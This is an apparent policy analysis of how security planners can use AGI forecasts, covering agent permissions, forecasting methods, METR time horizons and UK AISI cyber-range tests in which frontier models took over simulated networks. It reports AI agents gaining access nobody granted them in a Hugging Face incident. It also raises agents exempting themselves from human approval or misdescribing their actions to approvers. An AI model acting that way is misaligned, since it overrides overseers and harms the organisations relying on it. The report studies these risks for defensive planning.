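Geoff Mattson, chief executive of SecureAuth, thought it more practical for security leaders to ask whether they were ready for "artificial general authority". Organisations already let AI agents make meaningful decisions about sensitive systems, so Mattson wants them to build the necessary controls now. Galina Kho, chief strategy officer at Cyberbay, similarly said that risk is "defined more by permissions than by performance" and would ask about the worst thing an agent could do if it were wrong.

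A calculation with invented figures shows what this means. If an agent makes n payments a month, gets a fraction e of them wrong and can spend at most M on each, its mistakes cost on average no more than

n × e × M

An AI agent that makes 1,000 payments a month, gets 2 percent of them wrong and has a limit of $500 per payment can lose up to $10,000 a month. If a better agent gets only 0.1 percent wrong, and the company using it therefore raises the limit to $1 million, it can lose up to $1 million a month. That is a hundred times as much, even though the agent makes one mistake a month instead of 20.

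Attackers can exploit the same authority, and the agent need not be intelligent for this to work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published in May 2026, describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments in the agent's name. The logs look normal, so the company notices late.

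Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability, which belongs to an AI system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. They believe AI can stay under human oversight however capable it becomes. This is the part of their argument most open to challenge, because a capable system may gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. A company's permissions also don't limit an attacker's agent, which can use any access it steals.

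Townsend's article isn't a poll, so it can't show how common each view is. Most of the people it quotes also work for vendors, and some of their advice favours what their companies sell. Mattson's company sells identity management. Devvret Rishi, who calls recovery one of the primary safety nets in a world with AGI, works for Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery. But the six government agencies don't sell such products, and they recommend many of the same controls.

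### The measures and how they work

Limited permissions reduce what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and only the access its task needs, and checking that access again at each request. Its credentials should expire when the job is done, so that a thief can't use them for long. The purchasing agent could then read contracts and prepare payments, but an attacker who controlled it couldn't approve them. The agencies also recommend isolating agents from one another and preventing them from writing to the logs, so that an intruder can't easily spread to other agents or erase the evidence.

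An agent can prepare actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, but a person must approve them before they go ahead. The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators choose which actions need approval, because an agent given that choice could exempt itself. Approval takes time, and Townsend notes that companies will feel growing pressure to relax it as attacks and business speed up.

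In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, those that attackers already exploit and can exploit automatically. Agencies must also check whether anyone has already used the flaw, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's site, explains. A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Such deadlines are feasible only if teams can postpone other work. At one large agency, according to the company blog Paubox, only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day rule, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Britain's NCSC advises organisations to patch devices at the edge of the network first and work inwards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports.

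Reducing exposure also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet, because a flaw is much harder to use if an attacker can't reach the machine. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), tells organisations to list their systems, find out which ones the internet can reach and ask whether each needs to be reachable. The most urgent cases are administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial controls.

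Recovery limits the damage when other defences fail, although it can't retrieve stolen data. Organisations keep backups of their systems and data so that they can return to a state they trust. The agencies also want them to test their incident plans regularly, because a team that first tries to restore its backups during an attack may find that they don't work.

### Resilience as public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this approach to whole societies in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They argue that the main defences against misuse must be outside AI models. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a criminal will send it. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

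Their general aim is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They would reject the earlier calculation that weighs a measure's cost against the probability of a loss, because they see no sound basis for estimating that probability. Like RAND's centre, they favour "no regret" policies. Their examples include AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who adopt AI.

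A government that adopts one group of their proposals, though, is relying on a judgement about how AI will develop, even if it avoids the term AGI. They want to encourage competition and the release of open models, which could strengthen defenders but, as they admit, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

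In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan defend resilience against the writer Derek Thompson's view that AI's unpredictable abilities may justify extraordinary government restrictions. They argue that limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable bottleneck and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also point to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have long been better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can use them for free, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

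The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because attackers were far ahead for a time in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policies may be right but argues that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. It argues for strong defences on the grounds that AI is abnormal, so people can support resilience for nearly opposite reasons.

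### Whether the plan will go out of date

The main objection is that a plan designed for today's AI may be obsolete by the time an organisation has carried it out. This can happen quickly. The Black Hat MEA article reported that AI wasn't running cyberattacks from start to finish in the wild, but by August 2026 investigators were reconstructing what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate has warned it is no longer safe to assume attackers will be many months behind the most advanced models.

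Supporters reply that basic protections also work against stronger attackers. The Australian warning itself recommends prompt patching and fewer exposed systems, and NCSC-NZ says that the best defence "remains effective security controls". Many of these measures don't depend on outwitting the attacker. Even a brilliant intruder can't use an expired credential or destroy a backup that no network can reach.

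The reply is weaker for measures that depend on speed or on human judgement.

| Measure | Why it may hold against stronger AI | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | A hijacked agent has little access to misuse | The attacker finds a flaw that grants more access |
| Human approval | A person can refuse a harmful action | Too many requests, or an agent that misdescribes what it is doing |
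| Faster patching | A closed flaw is closed to everyone | The attacker uses the flaw before a patch exists |
| Less exposure | The attacker can't reach the system directly | The attacker enters through a supplier or an employee |
| Tested recovery | It works however the attacker got in | Stolen data, or physical damage |

Patching is the clearest problem. Even CISA's three-day deadline depends on a patch being available. Paubox relays figures showing that organisations took a median of 43 days to resolve flaws that attackers were known to exploit. In *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a summary by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, firms reported that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than their ability to respond.

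Combining several protections helps, but the benefit can shrink sharply as attackers improve. Suppose an attacker must get past four independent protections, with a 20 percent chance at each. The chance of passing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If better AI triples the chance at each protection to 60 percent, the chance of passing all four rises 81-fold to 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Real protections are also seldom independent, because one stolen administrator's password may defeat several at once. Martin's point about three decades of controls is therefore strong for today's attackers but less certain for much better ones.

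In Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, argues that faster patching is not enough and that organisations also need fewer internet-facing systems and better architecture. Rebuilding old systems may take years, so a forecast still matters for that work.

Many organisations don't yet have the basic protections the reply depends on. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for these organisations, but concede that federal action on resilience has been underwhelming.

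## How the dates are derived and how reliable they are

Most published dates for AGI come from one of four methods: surveying experts, pooling many people's estimates on forecasting platforms, working out how much computing power AGI might need, or extending a trend in what AI systems can do.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, AI researchers give either the year by which an event has a given chance of happening or its chance of happening by a given year. The survey's forecast is the median answer. The respondents know the technology well, and repeating a question over the years shows how their views change.

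The wording of the question can move the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. That would explain some delay, but 69 years is a long time for employers to forgo better and cheaper machines. More probably, respondents thought of different things when asked about "every task" and "all labour".

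Describing the same event differently in a survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The median forecast for full automation also fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116. A planner shouldn't rely on either date.

Surveys of AI researchers have two further weaknesses. People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers. Building AI systems is also a different skill from forecasting, so nobody knows how much weight the researchers' dates deserve.

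### Forecasting platforms

Platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from large numbers of people and reward accuracy. One common rule, the Brier score, gives a forecaster a penalty of

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely. Stating 70 percent gives an average penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90 percent raises it to 0.25, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. Pooling many forecasts also cancels out some individual errors, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions with clear answers.

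A forecasting platform has to define AGI precisely enough for someone to judge later whether it has arrived. Sarma and colleagues think this produces earlier dates than surveys do, since a narrow, checkable target is easier to reach than general ability. They report that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Elsewhere they put the Metaculus median at five years from 2025, so the date from a single platform depends on which question it asked and the month the forecast was taken.

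Some platforms let people bet real money, but their prices can be misleading for distant events. For example, a share might pay $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. At 5 percent interest, a trader certain of winning would pay only about 51 cents for it today. The market could therefore keep showing a 49 percent chance of AGI by 2040 even if well-informed traders were sure it wouldn't arrive by then. People with a financial interest in AI can also move the price cheaply when few others are trading.

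Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term forecasting either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, spent months discussing AI's risks with subject experts, and the two groups still disagreed substantially at the end.

### Models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, known as Biological Anchors, starts from the human brain. It estimates how much computation the brain performs, uses this to estimate how much computing power a developer would need to train a comparable AI system, and then projects when a developer could afford that much. In a simplified version, the waiting time is

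years = log(R) / log(g)

R is how many times more computing power AGI needs than today's largest training run uses, and g is the factor by which usable computing power grows each year. DeepMind's paper cites a fourfold yearly increase in computing power and a halving of the amount needed every eight months, which together make g about 11. If R is 1,000, AGI arrives in a little under three years, in late 2029.

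This pace probably can't last. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, writes that in about five years a computer cluster for training AI could cost $1 trillion, probably close to the most the US economy could sustain. If g falls to 2 after 2030, the date becomes late 2036 if R is a million and late 2046 if R is a billion.

The result therefore depends mainly on R, which nobody knows. Estimates of the brain's computing power alone differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more, and nobody has shown that a system with that much computing power would be as capable as a brain. Better data on the growth of computing power and algorithms has brought these models' central estimates forward from about 2040 to about 2030, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about R.

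Tom Davidson's model adds the feedback from AI speeding up AI research. In this model, AI might go from slightly accelerating research to fully replacing human researchers in only a few years. But this result depends largely on Davidson's assumptions about how quickly AI takes over research tasks. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically and independently replicated either model.

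### Extending the trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons come closer to direct measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has roughly this form:

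P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. It would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

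A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If this pace continues, the time needed to reach a horizon of H hours is

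months = 3.6 × log₂(H/27)

A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings (log₂ 74), or about 22 months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it takes about 43 months.

| Length of task | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 1.6 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
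| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The two-week task matters for planners who adopt the software trigger that Sarma and colleagues proposed. At the slower pace, the new starting point puts that trigger about six months earlier than the date previously calculated from a five-hour horizon.

The pace of doubling affects these dates more than the starting point does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that amounts to only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If METR gave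 harder tasks to stronger professionals, the true doubling time could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

The doubling time may also change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If each new doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, AI would reach the year-long task in about 17 months instead of 22. If each took 10 percent longer, it would take about 29 months. METR uses a constant doubling time because that fits the past data well, but the trend may not continue.

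### Why a year-long software task is not AGI

A model that reached the 2,000-hour mark in 2028 would have an even chance of completing a large, well-specified piece of software work. AGI requires much more than that. METR itself gives three reasons for not reading even an eight-hour horizon as the ability to automate every job:

- The human times come from people new to the task, such as a freelance contractor. An experienced employee who knows the project would often finish faster.
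- The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.
- A computer can mark the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic and its sample of human professionals as small and biased. METR itself says that few of the tasks punish mistakes and that none involves working with or against other AI agents. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a system that couldn't do well-defined tasks would be unlikely to manage messy ones. But the criticism makes it unsafe to treat the horizon as a measure of general ability.

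AI agents' time horizons can be much shorter in real work than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent when monitoring training runs, but 25 percent when writing code for the systems that serve AI models to users. On this evidence, the agents' 50 percent horizon for research at OpenAI was a few hours at most, compared with 27 hours for the best public models in METR's tests.

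The gap looks wider at a higher standard of reliability. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, so the delay would be short if performance on real work improved as quickly as test scores. The more serious problem is Naam's finding that it improves more slowly, at least at OpenAI.

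METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In other fields, AI may improve as steadily as it does in software while remaining far behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends, from different starting points, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though the data was weaker than for software. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

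A demanding definition of AGI covers nearly all cognitive work, so the date depends on the slowest essential field. Suppose AI's horizon in one such field is a thousandth of its horizon in software and doubles just as quickly. AI would then reach year-long tasks in that field in late 2031, ten doublings, or about three years, after it reaches them in software. If both horizons doubled every seven months, the date would be about 2036.

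Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours counts as one doubling, and so does going from 1,000 hours to 2,000, but there is no reason to assume that AI has improved by the same amount in both cases. The time-horizon graph can therefore be a good guide to future scores on similar tasks but a poor guide to the distance from AGI.

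People who expect AGI soon make the strong counterargument that AI may not need to master every field separately. If it becomes good enough at AI research, it could help to build systems that master the rest. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), because he suspects that ability consists largely of many separate skills. In that case, large gains in maths and coding would do little for other jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the biggest past advances in algorithms depended on large increases in computing power, which better software can't supply by itself. A year-long software horizon would make this feedback loop more plausible, but planners would still have to guess how far it would go.

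### How earlier forecasts turned out

Older AGI forecasts have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, they found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast, though the dataset was small.

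Forecast dates for AGI have mostly moved earlier since 2020. If AGI always seemed 20 years away, they would have moved one year later each year. Forecasters may still be wrong, but they aren't repeating the earlier mistake of always predicting AGI the same number of years ahead.

The newer record concerns AI progress in general and suggests that forecasters were too cautious. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he scored forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done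 well.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

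FrontierMath shows how quickly AI has improved at mathematics, but its results should be read with some caution. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's score. Mathematics also suits current training methods because a computer can check many of the answers, so someone who underestimated progress in mathematics may not have underestimated progress towards general ability by nearly as much.

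*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an AI Forecast Ledger website that grades prominent public predictions, shows a worse record. By August, only one of its five settled predictions had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

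The two records conflict less than they seem to. The website selects attention-grabbing predictions and counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss. Three of its four misses were company leaders' predictions for 2025, which fits Todd's finding that such leaders' predictions were somewhat early. Two of the misses concerned workplaces, where a capability takes time to spread. But neither record tests predicted dates for AGI, which nobody can score until AGI arrives or the dates pass.

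Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress this year. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's overall pace had about doubled, mostly because of AI.

### Commercial interests and self-fulfilling forecasts

AI companies profit when investors, customers and recruits expect rapid progress, and their leaders are also among the best-known forecasters. Anthropic, for example, stated in its stock market flotation documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Such a statement warns investors about a risk and also advertises the product. This commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the companies, but it doesn't prove their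 forecasts wrong, and Todd found company leaders closer to the truth than superforecasters.

That evidence is hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones reports that critics also question whether METR can serve as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version, so even she had to base her conclusions on what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

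Sarma and colleagues point out that investment is only partly independent of the forecasts, because the biggest spenders often publish the most aggressive ones. Some treat investment as independent evidence because companies are risking their own money. In 2025, the largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure. But a company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is near.

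Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a shared target for the industry, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2030 could attract the money and staff that make that date possible. An alarming forecast can instead delay AGI if it leads governments or companies to slow development. Critics might then call the forecast a failure, even though it helped prevent what it predicted. A planner should therefore check whether a forecast assumes that nobody intervenes, as the AI Futures Project's does.

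### RAND's rating of the signals

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence that people use to judge how soon AGI might arrive.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AGI needs more than computing power |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
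| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium | Assumes that current methods and tests remain relevant |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the result |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how quickly AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts AGI. The direction of forecasts is rated high because surveys, platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but they could all be wrong. These sources are also less independent than they look, because forecasters share social circles and many read the same METR graph.

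When forecasts keep moving earlier for years, forecasters have probably been too slow to learn from the evidence. If they had made full use of it, they couldn't have predicted which way their next revision would go, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. A planner might therefore allow for dates somewhat earlier than the latest median. The allowance should be modest, since the AI Futures Project pushed its dates further into the future in 2025 before moving them earlier again.

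### Using a date in a security plan

A planner can use published dates as test cases. For example, a hospital group could ask whether it would still buy a new backup system if AGI arrived in 2028, in 2035 or after 2047. If the answer is yes for all three, the group can decide without agreeing on a date. Better forecasts are worth seeking when the answer depends on the date.

Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little operationally. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but the difference matters to an organisation starting a three-year project in December 2026. The project would finish in December 2029, just before 2030 and too late for 2027.

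A median date does not show how likely AGI is in the years that follow it. Many people believe that AGI will either come before 2030 or take much longer, because the current growth in computing power will become too expensive to sustain. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 50 percent by the end of 2030, 10 percent in the five years after that, and 40 percent later or never. If 2030 passes without AGI, only the last two possibilities remain. The chance over the next five years is then 10/50, or 20 percent, so a security manager in 2031 would be wrong to assume that AGI was overdue.

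Low confidence in the dates does not justify inaction. Rachel Steratore, who co-wrote the RAND report, said in November that now is the time to prepare for AI that helps build its successors, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

Some kinds of evidence could narrow the range of dates within a year or two. The most useful for planners would be regular figures from several companies on the length of real tasks that AI can complete. If that length began doubling about every four months, Naam's case for delay would be much weaker. If it fell further behind the length of tasks AI can complete in tests, dates based on METR's trend would deserve less weight.

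Better evidence about the causes of recent progress would also help. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, progress could slow when spending does, but if AI is causing most of the acceleration, as METR believes, progress could keep accelerating. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would let outsiders test them, though that might not settle the question.

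Judging general ability requires evidence from outside software. Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and complete long, multi-step projects. They would also have forecasters predict intermediate milestones, because those forecasts can be scored long before AGI arrives.

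## Whether dangerous cyber capabilities arrive before general intelligence

Planners who can't rely on a date for AGI can ask whether AI will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks before it matches people at most cognitive tasks. If so, AGI is the wrong event to plan around, because the damage could begin before it arrives. Much of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which researchers test attack or defence skills. The most informative results come from two ranges that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used in 2026.

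### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

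The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

Other models soon did as well or better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview doubled the original's success rate. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers around the industrial equipment.

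AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, built with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators have to use a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each machine looks for intrusions. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models received one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and no hints.

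On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Other results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Did not solve Cooling Tower | Digital Watch |
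| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 | Constantin |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models also formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before.

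Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that a model would always succeed. By the usual 95 percent standard, they are compatible with any true success rate above p, where

p¹² = 0.05

This gives a p of about 78 percent. All 12 runs also attacked the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed against a different one.

The price of an attempt matters at least as much as the success rate. Twenty hours of an expert's time on the much easier Last Ones would cost about $5,000 at the $500,000 annual salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used to price attacks. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could succeed against real companies only once in a hundred tries and still spend less than $17,000 per break-in on average.

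### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the machines lacked the latest patches and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

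AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to reach themselves. The models still had no login credentials. AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test therefore shows what the models can do once an attacker is inside, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could get inside.

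Other conditions made the test harder. The network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. Nobody guided the models, and AISI thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a reasonable floor for the models' skill, but not for the danger to a well-run company, whose security staff might notice an intruder within the first hour.

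Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, wrote that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

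### What has happened outside the laboratory

By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

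Most of the recorded flaws were already in the software, though, and developers can fix a flaw once someone reports it. Large companies are now doing this on an unprecedented scale. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies use Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a paper on 13 large American firms in the project. These firms disclosed about 120 percent more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which can't join, but only about 40 percent more when compared with 26 large firms from outside China. The first figure therefore probably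 overstates the model's contribution.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to fix it. VulnCheck critically reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have made some repairs that the ledger doesn't show, but it would take thousands of them to close the gap.

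The PHP emergency of October 2026 is one example of this race. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had exploited the flaws on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

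In this case defenders used AI to find the flaws first, and the fix reached most sites in time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that people called the period "Black October" because critical flaws in PHP, the software platform GitLab and other products came out so close together. The pace strained emergency responders, which Lambert reads as a sign that the system was working. That may be right for one month, but a team that works every weekend for a month will have less capacity the next.

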